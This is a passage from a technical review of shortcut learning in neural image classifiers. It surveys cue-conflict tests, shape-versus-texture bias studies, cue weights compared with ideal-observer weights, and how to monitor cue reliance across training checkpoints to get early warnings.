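The prospects are better for someone who doesn't know the cue, because the outputs can split into groups without anyone having labelled the background. But the XOR network's errors don't reliably mark the minority examples until the end of Phase I. Much later, if the agreement rate leaves enough minority examples, the network learns XOR and the errors disappear, although the shortcut neurons remain. The errors are informative only between those two points, which the theorems express in terms of quantities, such as the agreement rate, that are unknown when the cue is unknown.

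## Controlled tasks that separate one cue from another

In the theoretical models, the equations show how much a network relies on each feature. In a real network, researchers have to measure this, most easily with images in which they control each cue separately.

### A two-by-two grid

Suppose researchers train a network to put images of striped circles in class A and dotted squares in class B. Shape and texture always agree in these images, so the network can reach perfect accuracy on images like them by using either cue or both. The researchers then test it on dotted circles and striped squares. If the network puts a dotted circle in class A, its answer follows the shape, whereas class B would follow the texture.

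The cue-choice rate is the share of conflict images that the network labels according to a given cue. With two classes, and shape as the core feature, the texture-choice rate is 100% minus conflict accuracy, so it can't give an earlier warning than conflict accuracy. Two classes also make guessing hard to recognise, because a network that ignores both cues has a texture-choice rate of about 50%, the same as one that follows each cue half the time. With ten classes, random guesses match the texture only 10% of the time, and most match neither cue.

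*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) set a low-level cue against a high-level one. The network favoured the low-level cue when both were equally present. When the researchers added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network also began to use the high-level cue. The symbols took by far the most epochs to learn, while the other cues all took fewer than 100. The paper suggests that networks learn whichever solution takes fewer training steps to reach.

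### From answers to cue weights

Choice rates treat a narrow win for texture the same as an overwhelming one. Logistic regression gives more detail. Code each cue as +1 if it points to class A and −1 if it points to class B, and fit

log(probability of A / probability of B) = constant + *w*(shape) × shape + *w*(texture) × texture

The left-hand side is the log-odds. Each weight is how much its cue changes the log-odds when the other cue stays fixed, so it directly measures reliance on that cue.

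Fitting the regression to a network's final answers can fail. If every answer follows the texture, the best-fitting texture weight is infinite. It is safer to use the log-odds that the network itself assigns, averaged over the images in each cell of the grid. Here is an invented example:

| | Texture points to A | Texture points to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape points to A** | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| **Shape points to B** | +3.0 | −4.0 |

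A cue's weight is half the difference between the average score when the cue points to A and the average when it points to B. For texture this is (3.5 + 3.5)/2 = 3.5, and for shape it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

The test needs all four cells because the matched cells, where the cues agree, give only the sum of the weights (4.0), and the conflict cells give only the difference (3.0). A network with weights of 5.0 and 2.0 would have the same conflict scores as this one, although its weight on shape is four times as large (2.0 instead of 0.5).

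Weights can also show a shortcut that conflict accuracy misses, as in the earlier example, where the core feature contributed 0.5 to the score and the colour contributed 0.4.

### How much weight a cue deserves

A large weight on a cue can be reasonable, since a cue that usually gives the right answer is worth using. Perception researchers assess a weight by comparing it with the weight an ideal observer would give, meaning a hypothetical observer that combines the available evidence in the statistically best way. For example, when people judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch, the ideal observer weights each sense by 1 divided by the variance of its estimates. People come close to this, and rely more on touch as the visual information gets noisier.

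For two-valued cues, the ideal weights follow from Bayes' rule. If the classes are equally common, a cue that is right with probability *p* makes its class *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as the other. When the cues' errors are independent within each class, these odds multiply, so their logarithms add up. The best weight for each cue is therefore

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The log-odds are 2.94 for a cue that is right 95% of the time, 1.10 for one that is right 75% of the time, and zero for a coin flip. When the 95% and 75% cues conflict, the ideal observer's log-odds favour the 95% cue by the difference, 1.85 (calculated before rounding), which is a probability of about 86%. If the observer has to name one class, it follows the 95% cue every time, so a cue-choice rate of 100% can be fully warranted.

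Suppose that in the training data for the network in the table, shape was right 95% of the time and texture 75%. The ideal weights are then 2.94 for shape and 1.10 for texture. The network's weights are 0.5 and 3.5, so it relies far too much on texture and far too little on shape. Comparing the ratio of the weights as well as their sizes helps, because an overconfident network has inflated weights on every cue. The ideal ratio here is 2.7 to 1 in favour of shape, and the network's is 7 to 1 in favour of texture.

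Relying on a cue only as much as the training data warrants can still be dangerous, because the benchmark depends on how reliable the cue was in training. A hospital tag that warrants a weight of 2.94 at one hospital may warrant none at the next. The parity networks in the theory section gave their shortcut a score of log 9 ≈ 2.2 at an agreement rate of 90%, which is the ideal weight for a network that has not yet learned the core feature. By this standard, they were not over-relying on the shortcut at that stage, even though they got the minority examples wrong.

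Over-reliance can also occur when neither source of information is spurious. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) compared multimodal language models with an ideal observer. On a task about distances in a maze, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone and much worse with images alone, so it should have given the image very little weight when it had both, but it gave the image too much. On a task about line lengths, however, many models reduced the weight of the image when it was noisy.

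### When every cue is equally valid

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) extended the grid to several cues. Its design, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people switch between sorting rules. Every cue has the same number of values, *L*, and in the training images all the cues point to the same label. The test images cover every combination of cue values. The "unbiased accuracy" for each cue is the share of test images to which the network assigns the label that cue points to.

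A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/*L* for every other cue. With three classes (*L* = 3), a score of 33% for shape indicates that the network does not use shape. The score comes entirely from images in which shape and colour happen to indicate the same class.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points, on simple drawn objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. The networks scored close to 100% on colour. Two kinds stayed at 33% on the other cues, while the third, a ResNet20, also learned to use scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. When the cue they relied on most was left out, the networks turned to scale for the objects and gender for the faces.

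Since every cue predicts the training label perfectly, the order of preference must come from the networks, the training method or the way the cues appear in the pixels. Scimeca and colleagues explain it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a cue. Simple functions take up far more of the parameter space than complicated ones, so training is more likely to find a simple one. Their measurements supported this explanation, as solutions based on the preferred cues were more abundant and lay in flatter regions of the loss.

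On the faces, no single cue accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on matched images, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect an extra, unlabelled cue. That is possible, but a majority vote among the three known cues would look similar, getting every matched image right and scoring 75% for each cue. Cue weights could help distinguish the two explanations, since the three known cues would fully predict the answers of a network that voted but not those of a network with a hidden cue.

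### Reliable cues and easy cues

WCST-ML equalises how well the cues predict the label, but not how easy they are to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies both properties, which it calls predictivity and availability. Each artificial example begins with two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number gives the right class in a chosen share of cases. The researchers multiply each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by a size factor, then add the two results to make the input. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

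To measure reliance, they feed a trained network 900 artificial inputs that evenly cover all combinations of the two numbers. They score how closely its answers match a shortcut-only rule's and subtract the same score for a core-only rule. The result runs from −1 (core only) to +1 (shortcut only). The *shortcut bias* is this result minus the optimal classifier's, so it counts only reliance that the statistics do not justify.

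The simple formula log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) doesn't apply to these data, because the two numbers remain correlated within each class (the correlation is 0.6). If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the formulas for the data give a best core weight about 2.5 times the best shortcut weight, compared with only 1.2 times without the correlation. If the core feature stays at 90% and the shortcut is right about 78% of the time, the shortcut's best weight is zero, because it adds no information to the core feature.

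When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. If its size advantage was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. Purely linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. A proof that uses several approximations gives the same contrast between linear and nonlinear networks.

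The linear classifier in the theory section did prefer a large shortcut at first, but later lost most of that preference. Hermann and colleagues tested their networks after 100 epochs, by which time any early preference in the linear networks could have disappeared.

Size also matters in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive and varied the agreement rate of the background. As that rate rose, conflict accuracy fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised conflict accuracy again.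 Reliance on the background can therefore differ even at the same agreement rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to predict a shortcut.

### Shape against texture

The best-known cue-conflict test uses photographs and comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It examined convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, that had trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They chose this method over removing the texture with silhouettes or outlines because such pictures look so unlike the training photographs that networks may fail on them for that reason alone.

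They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. The shape score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, and the standard ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Much of that weight on texture may have been justified. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes. On ImageNet, the correct label was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, so local patterns are highly informative there. On Stylized-ImageNet, a version in which each photograph has the style of a random painting, this fell to 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised version, where texture no longer predicts the label, had a shape score of 81%.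 But nobody knows how predictive shape or texture is on ImageNet, so we can't calculate ideal weights and determine how much of the texture preference was excessive.

### Changing the test changes the verdict

In the style-transfer images, the texture also fills the background. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background to white, as in experiments with children, where the texture stays on the object. They also changed the test to use three images per trial: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape and one with its texture. They recorded which of the other two images was closer to the anchor in the network's last layer before the output.

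With the background texture left in, this procedure gave ResNet-50 a shape score of 2%, compared with about 20% under the original. With a white background, the same network slightly favoured shape, and several other networks had shape scores of 70% to 80%. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they scored supervised networks by their classifications, so the background affects shape scores under both procedures.

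A ResNet-50 with random parameters, one of their baselines, also had a strong shape preference, so such a test may mislead early in training. The anchor and the shape match covered the same pixels, which could make their representations similar in any network. Moving the shapes to random positions removed this overlap, and the networks varied more but still favoured shape. Similarity between representations is also closer to a measure of whether a cue can be decoded than of whether the network relies on it.

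Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to conflict images altogether. The "texture" in these images also carries colour and pieces of shape, and the human participants had chosen their answers by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by shuffling the squares of a coarse grid, and local shape by shuffling the squares of a finer one. They smoothed away texture with an edge-preserving filter and removed colour.

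| Weakened cue | People | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

The figures are shares of the accuracy on the original images. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this dependence. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

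A network can give these results and still follow texture when the cues conflict. Suppose its texture weight is 4 and its shape weight is 3. Removing the texture leaves a score of 3 for the right class, so the answer stays correct. Making the texture misleading changes the score to 3 − 4 = −1, so the answer is wrong. A suppression test would suggest that the network hardly needs texture, but the network would still fail in a deployment where texture misleads. The conflict test is closer to the failure people worry about with shortcuts.

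Suppression has its own problem, which Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out. Shuffling an image may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing it does. To put both on one scale, they describe each image by a fixed set of measurements and compute *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a transformation is

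damage = 1 − *J*(weakened images) / *J*(original images)

One experiment compared blurring, which weakens texture, with bending the image along a grid, which disrupts shape. When both damaged the image equally, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, so texture seemed to matter more.

This reversal is not conclusive either. Jiang and colleagues used bending instead of shuffling, which may explain part of the difference. Their blur also damaged shape. In a check of the methods, it reduced one of the two shape measures to 57% of its original value, whereas bending left both texture measures at about 81%. The damage scale also depends on the measurements they chose, which may not capture everything a network can use.

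### What a ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find faults in both the conflict images and their scoring. They asked 88 people to identify the cues, and agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Many images contain a texture that people can't reliably name, so a model's failure to follow it is weak evidence about which cue the model prefers.

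Because the shape score is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how often the network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture right on 2% has a shape score of 80%, and so does one that gets them right on 80% and 20%. A rising shape score may only mean that the network has become worse at recognising texture.

Limiting the answers to a few categories also changes the result. If a network's top guess is "rabbit" but "rabbit" isn't on the list, its next guess, "cat", becomes its answer and may count as a correct use of shape. Across the ImageNet-trained CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, accuracy on the conflict images averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all labels allowed, and 20% and 30% with the restricted list. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape share of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted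 list.

REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the old test, shows shape and texture in cleaner forms and scores each cue separately by how high its label ranks among all the network's guesses. First place counts as 1, second place as 1/2, and so on. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on the new test, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Networks trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to their inputs had looked strongly shape-biased on the old test. On the new one, their preference did not differ significantly from the baseline, and they did not use either cue more.

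The separate scores are a clear improvement, but the new images may not measure the same thing, because recognising a cue on its own is different from following it when another cue conflicts with it. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that training methods meant to promote shape raised the shape score, which assumes that those methods work as intended.

### Running the test at every checkpoint

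The problem with ratios is worse during training, because a network's response to both cues can grow tenfold without changing the ratio. Each checkpoint therefore needs the share of all answers that match each cue and the share that match neither. This works best with more than two classes.

The test set should contain matched and conflict images, so that researchers can estimate both weights, as well as images with one cue weakened. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination. The test set should stay the same throughout the run, or a change in the images could look like a change in the network. It also has to be large enough to detect small changes. With 400 conflict images, a choice rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a rise of two or three points between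 checkpoints could easily be noise. If researchers use the results to decide when to stop training, they need fresh images for the final evaluation.

Two kinds of comparison network help to interpret the scores. Untrained networks with several different random initializations give the scores to expect before any learning, which may be far from 50%, as Tartaglini and colleagues found. Networks trained on data in which the cue carries no information give the test's false alarm rate. They also show how much accuracy a network loses to blurring or shuffling when it had no reason to learn the cue.

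Comparing a network's weights with the ideal weights can be misleading at early checkpoints, when all the weights are still small. Suppose that at step 500 the texture weight is 0.5 and the shape weight 0.1, while the ideal weights are 1.10 and 2.94. Neither weight exceeds its ideal value, but their ratio already favours texture when it should favour shape. An alarm triggered only when the texture weight exceeds 1.10 may come late, and one based only on the ratio will respond to noise while both weights are near zero. A reasonable compromise is to require both a texture weight clearly above the range of the comparison networks and a ratio that favours texture more than the ideal observer's does.

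## Cue use measured from checkpoint to checkpoint

A cue test on one checkpoint shows what a network relies on then. It is useful as an early warning only if the result helps predict what the network will rely on at the end of training. Few studies have repeated a test often enough to check this, and their results vary a lot. Some networks settled on a cue within ten epochs, while others went from ignoring a texture to relying on it within a single epoch.

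### Shape preference over a training run

The oldest of these studies, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), took its test from research on how children learn words. A child who learns a new name for an object usually extends it to things of the same shape, not the same colour. The study used a three-image test like that of Tartaglini and colleagues, but with a colour match instead of a texture match.

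"Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks: A Shape Bias Case Study" tested 15 copies of Inception, an image network trained on ImageNet, that differed only in their random starting parameters. On 50 sets of laboratory photographs, the average shape score rose from 0.448 early in training to 0.628 at the end. On 30 sets of photographs from the web, it rose from 0.593 to 0.958. The preference for shape appeared long before the networks converged, so an early measurement correctly indicated the direction of the preference for the group as a whole.

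Individual networks were harder to predict. Within a single run, the score swung by up to three standard deviations. If the standard deviation is the one among the finished networks (0.049), the largest swing was about 0.15, or seven of the 50 sets. The 50 sets contained only ten distinct combinations of objects, each on five backgrounds, so a few borderline cases could account for much of the swing. Test accuracy was nearly identical across the 15 networks and had no clear correlation with the shape score, so it would not have revealed these swings. Ritter and colleagues did not compare each network's early score with its own final score, the comparison needed for early detection.

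In one case, the early measurement matched the later ones. The researchers trained a second network on top of a frozen Inception network, and the second network's shape score stayed constant throughout training, at about the Inception network's level. This is weaker evidence for relying on early measurements than it may seem, because the test measures similarity between representations, and those representations came from the frozen network.

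*Shape or Texture* (2021) followed a ResNet50 through 18 checkpoints over 90 epochs and counted how many dimensions of its representation encoded shape and how many encoded texture. The share for texture fell and the share for shape grew, faster on Stylized ImageNet than on ordinary photographs. These counts are closer to measuring what can be decoded from the representation than what the network relies on, so they don't show that its answers shifted from texture to shape.

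Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitated a growing child's eyesight. The images started out blurred, almost colourless and without faint contrasts, and gradually became normal. In the main version, each epoch represented two months of a child's life. Every five epochs, the researchers tested the network's answers on sharp cue-conflict images like those of Geirhos and colleagues.

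The shape score was high by about epoch 10, the equivalent of 20 months, and then stayed fairly stable in all three training runs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images averaged about 0.43 and preferred texture throughout, so an early measurement would have distinguished the two kinds of training. At epoch 10 the shape-preferring network had seen hardly any fine textures, but its preference persisted after they appeared in the training images.

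In a control experiment, Lu and colleagues showed another network the same mixture of blurred and sharp images in random order. Its final shape score was markedly lower than that of the network that saw them in developmental order. The gap appeared only after the first 20 months, so a test at epoch 10 would have missed it.

### A new training stage can undo an early result

In all of those experiments, the link between cue and label stayed the same throughout training. Park and colleagues changed it partway through. In their main experiment, each image is a CIFAR-10 photograph with a texture blended over it, and each of the ten textures belongs to one class. With ten classes, an agreement rate of 10% is chance level, so the texture carries no information about the label. For an agreement rate *p* and *K* classes, the information in bits is

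log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)]

Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits. The texture supplies 0.13 bits at an agreement rate of 25%, 1.72 bits at 75% and all 3.32 bits at 100%.

Besides matched and conflict images, Park and colleagues used two views that each weaken one cue. Texture-suppressed images show only the photograph, slightly faded. Object-suppressed images blend 90% texture with 10% blurred, low-contrast photograph, so some of the object may still be recognisable.

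The researchers first trained two kinds of network, a small CNN and a ResNet18, at a fixed agreement rate. They then fine-tuned the networks (continued training them) on new data in which texture was a strong shortcut. The table gives averages over both kinds of network and three runs of each. Texture choice is the cue-choice rate for texture.

| Early agreement rate | Conflict accuracy before fine-tuning | Texture choice before fine-tuning | Conflict accuracy after 1 epoch | Texture choice after 1 epoch | Texture choice after 48 epochs |
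|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 0.243 | 0.290 | 0.017 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.154 | 0.558 | 0.006 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| 75% | 0.088 | 0.747 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the early agreement rate was 10%, the networks ignored texture before fine-tuning. They got 69.5% of the conflict images wrong, and if those errors had fallen evenly on the nine wrong classes, 7.7% of all answers would have matched the texture, close to the 6.8% that did. One epoch later, 82.7% of answers matched the texture. The earlier measurement was accurate for its checkpoint but gave no indication of how the networks would behave in the next stage.

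The early readings put the groups in the right order after one epoch of fine-tuning. By epoch 48 the order had disappeared, because every network classified every conflict image by its texture. The final result depended on the last data the networks saw.

The effect of the early stage lasted longer on easier tasks. In a version with handwritten digits, a small CNN with an early agreement rate of 25% still had a conflict accuracy of 0.633 after one epoch of shortcut-rich fine-tuning. In a task with simple drawn shapes, a CNN that started with random textures reached a conflict accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.056 for one that saw the shortcut from the beginning. Matched accuracy barely distinguished the two, at 0.877 and 0.894 respectively.

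Freezing most of the network doesn't prevent shortcut learning either. Park and colleagues trained only a new classifier on top of seven fixed sets of image features, most of them from pretrained networks. Average texture choice rose from 0.049 at an agreement rate of 10% to 0.855 at 100%. In Ritter and colleagues' experiment the frozen network passed its preference on, but here the same features led to very different preferences because the new classifier could weight them differently. A cue test on a pretrained network therefore can't replace one on the finished classifier.

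These results suggest that a network should be tested whenever its training data change, and several more times soon afterwards. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 500 steps at a batch size of 100. Park and colleagues saved no results between the start of fine-tuning and the end of its first epoch, so the rise from 0.068 to 0.827 could have happened within the first few dozen steps or gradually over the whole epoch.

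The experiment also doesn't establish a lead time for texture choice. The learning curves show conflict accuracy and texture choice but not matched accuracy, which Park and colleagues describe only as saturating near 1.0 after fine-tuning. Texture choice had no visible lead over conflict accuracy because both changed sharply between the same two measurements.

Reliance can also fall quickly. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) started with CIFAR-10 networks that had learned a marker patch as a shortcut involving the automobile class. Adding the patch to 9,000 test images of other objects changed 33.5% of the predictions, compared with 1.2% for networks without the shortcut. After 50 training steps on counterexamples, the patch changed about 10.1% of predictions, and accuracy on automobiles had risen from 48.3% to 80.5%. The same number of steps on comparable images without the patch helped less in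 all five runs, by an average of 14.6 percentage points. At a batch size of 128, 50 steps cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of an epoch, so someone who saves one checkpoint per epoch could miss a change like this.

### Optimizers and learning rates

The training method also affects how long a network keeps a shortcut, even when the data is the same. Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, so a parameter with small but consistent gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. In several of the theoretical models, the network learned the shortcut faster because the shortcut's gradient was larger, so Adam should reduce the difference in speed.

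Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved a version of this for a two-layer network. One input number separates the two classes fairly well, and using a second as well allows a more accurate boundary. Every neuron ends up using only the first number under gradient descent, but many neurons learn to use both under a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient.

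They also compared the two methods on the Dominoes images, with the digit as a shortcut at an agreement rate of 95%:

| Worst-group accuracy | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit half blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| After retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam helped, but its network still failed on most of the worst group. The bottom row shows that both networks had learned a good deal about the photographs that they didn't use in their predictions. On Boolean staircases like those of Qiu and colleagues, Adam's network also contained more of the core feature and less of the shortcut than SGD's at a similar training loss. After last-layer retraining, the correlation with the core feature was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD, while the correlation with the shortcut was 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD.

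Most of these comparisons come from finished networks, so we can't tell from them whether an early cue test would have predicted the outcome. Still, they mean that an alarm threshold calibrated on SGD runs may be wrong for Adam runs.

The learning rate can matter even more. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at many learning rates until they fitted every training image. On Colored MNIST with an agreement rate of 97.5%, accuracy on a test set where colour no longer predicted the digit ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for a ResNet18 and from 55.7% to 86.4% for a ResNet50. Accuracy rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. In a separate comparison on the same data, changing only the batch size moved accuracy between 68.4% and 90.3%, which fits Li and colleagues'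 argument that randomness in training affects the balance between shortcut and core feature.

Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate through the size of the network's scores. At both low and high rates, the network starts by using the shortcut, so it gets the majority right and the minority wrong. A high rate makes the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in both its correct answers and its errors. When the predicted class leads by *m* in score, the loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)) for a correct prediction and log(1 + e^*m*) for an incorrect one.

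In a batch with 95 majority and 5 minority examples, errors on the 5 minority examples account for 47% of the total loss when *m* is 2 and 99% when *m* is 6. At the higher value, the loss pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also became very confident in its shortcut, but it had far fewer minority examples to counteract it.

In line with this explanation, networks did better on the balanced test set if minority examples had dominated the loss of a training batch at some point. These examples' peak share of the loss correlated very strongly with final accuracy. The peak could serve as a warning signal, but measuring it requires knowing which examples belong to the minority, and nobody can be sure that it has passed until training ends.

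For a more direct comparison between early and late training, Barsbey and colleagues classified individual neurons in a ResNet18 by whether their activity distinguished digits better than colours. At the high learning rate, nearly all the neurons that favoured digits after about step 10 still did at the end, whereas those that favoured colours often switched. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because most neurons in both networks favoured digits by the end (55.4% in one and 85.9% in the other). The researchers argue that these proportions are too small to account for the difference.

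For early detection, this means that an early digit neuron in that network was a good sign of a later one, but an early colour neuron was a poor sign of a later colour neuron. An alarm based on colour neurons at step 10 would have described the network correctly at that point but often been wrong about how it would develop. The measure also shows only what makes neurons respond, not how much the output relies on them.

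The effect of the learning rate itself seems to set in early. Barsbey and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images at a rate of 0.1, then lowered it to 0.001 after a varying number of steps. Lowering it at step 1,000, only two epochs with batches of 100 images, gave almost the full benefit of the high rate. But they measured that benefit in ordinary test accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show when reliance on any particular cue became fixed.

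Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, can greatly delay the change. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with an added shortcut and an agreement rate of 95%. With very weak decay, the overall size of the parameters kept growing and the networks kept relying on the shortcut. With moderate decay, the size peaked and then fell by up to 21.6%, and accuracy on clean images reached about 58%. Very strong decay prevented the networks from learning.

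Even the networks with moderate decay still relied on the shortcut. At a decay strength of 0.1, the paper's measure of reliance was 0.7, compared with 1.0 for a network trained with a perfect shortcut. Like the parity networks in the theory section, these networks seem to have learned the core feature while continuing to use the shortcut. An early alarm would therefore have correctly detected the reliance, but an accuracy estimate based on that alarm could have been too low.

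### Classes that networks learn first

All these tests need a known cue. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts without choosing a texture or colour in advance. They treated each image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that the network uses to recognise a class.

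The researchers first trained a ResNet18 on artificial images in four classes, one of which contained frequencies from only a single band. The network learned this class first, within 500 steps, whether its band was the lowest or the highest, so the order of learning depended on how distinctive the class was rather than on its frequency.

The next experiment used ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Two classes had unusual average frequency spectra, which were computed before training. Zebra pictures had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures were unusually weak at almost all frequencies. Both classes also stood out during the first 1,200 training steps.

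After training, Wang and colleagues kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a class and removed the rest from every test image. They suspected a shortcut if the network still recognised the class and also assigned many other images to it. These are the results for the relevant classes:

| Class | Stood out early | Still recognised | Other images assigned to this class | Identified as a shortcut |
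|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Yes | 80% | 11.8% | Yes |
| Hummingbird | Yes | 40% | 2.0% | No |
| Container ship | No | 54% | 18.9% | Yes |
| Siamese cat | No | 80% | 3.6% | No |

The early signal flagged two of the ten classes, one with a shortcut and one without, and missed the other shortcut class. Two classes picked at random would include at least one of the two shortcut classes 38% of the time, so the zebra result fits the idea that early learning predicts shortcuts but is weak evidence for it. The zebra shortcut itself looks real, since the network classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence.

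A class can also be easy to learn because of legitimate features, and fast learning doesn't show which cue made it easy. Shortcuts also depend on the network. A ResNet50 trained on the same ten classes had shortcuts for airliners and container ships, but its zebra shortcut was much weaker. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the spectrum of the training images alone.

### Setting an alarm threshold

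To use repeated measurements of cue use as an early warning, researchers need to know how much the measurements vary when nothing is wrong. Networks trained on the same data can differ considerably. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that language model training runs disagreed on data unlike the training data, both during training and after convergence. Setting a warning threshold therefore requires more than one run.

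This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Suppose a task has ten classes, and the texture agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. The researchers first train nine control networks, each from a different random start, on images whose textures carry no information, and run the cue test at every checkpoint. The highest texture-choice rate at any checkpoint in any control run is 16%, so they use 16% as the alarm threshold.

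Taking the highest value over whole runs accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm that come with repeated testing. If a tenth control network behaves like the other nine, its highest reading has a one in ten chance of being the highest of all. The false alarm rate is therefore about 10% per run, however many checkpoints there are. The researchers would need 19 control networks to lower it to 5%.

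They then train a network on the images with the shortcut:

| Step | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Gap | Texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 10% |
| 100 | 22% | 14% | 8 points | 13% |
| 200 | 38% | 21% | 17 points | 19% |
| 300 | 52% | 24% | 28 points | 31% |
| 400 | 64% | 22% | 42 points | 46% |
| 800 | 88% | 15% | 73 points | 74% |
| 1,600 | 95% | 12% | 83 points | 82% |

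Texture choice first exceeds 16% at step 200. Suppose the researchers count the problem as visible in accuracy once conflict accuracy is at least 30 points below matched accuracy, which happens at step 400. The measured lead time is then 400 − 200 = 200 steps. Because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, texture choice could have passed 16% at any point between steps 100 and 200, and the accuracy gap could have reached 30 points at any point between steps 300 and 400. The true lead time is therefore between 100 and 300 steps.

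But this comparison favours texture choice, because its threshold comes from control networks while the 30-point threshold for the accuracy gap is arbitrary. If the largest accuracy gap in any control run was 6 points, the researchers could use 6 points as the accuracy threshold. The gap in the table passes that threshold at step 100, so the lead time becomes 100 − 200 = −100 steps. Texture choice appeared to give an early warning only because the accuracy threshold was stricter.

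A real study would repeat the shortcut run from several random starts and report the spread of lead times, including runs in which the alarm never triggered. It would also need new control networks after any change of optimizer, learning rate, batch size or weight decay. The researchers could compare early and final readings across runs to see whether one predicts the other. If texture choice at step 200 does not correlate with texture choice at the end, the alarm may still detect a shortcut that is present at step 200, but the researchers can't use it to predict which runs will keep the shortcut.

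## Finding the shortcut in early predictions and errors

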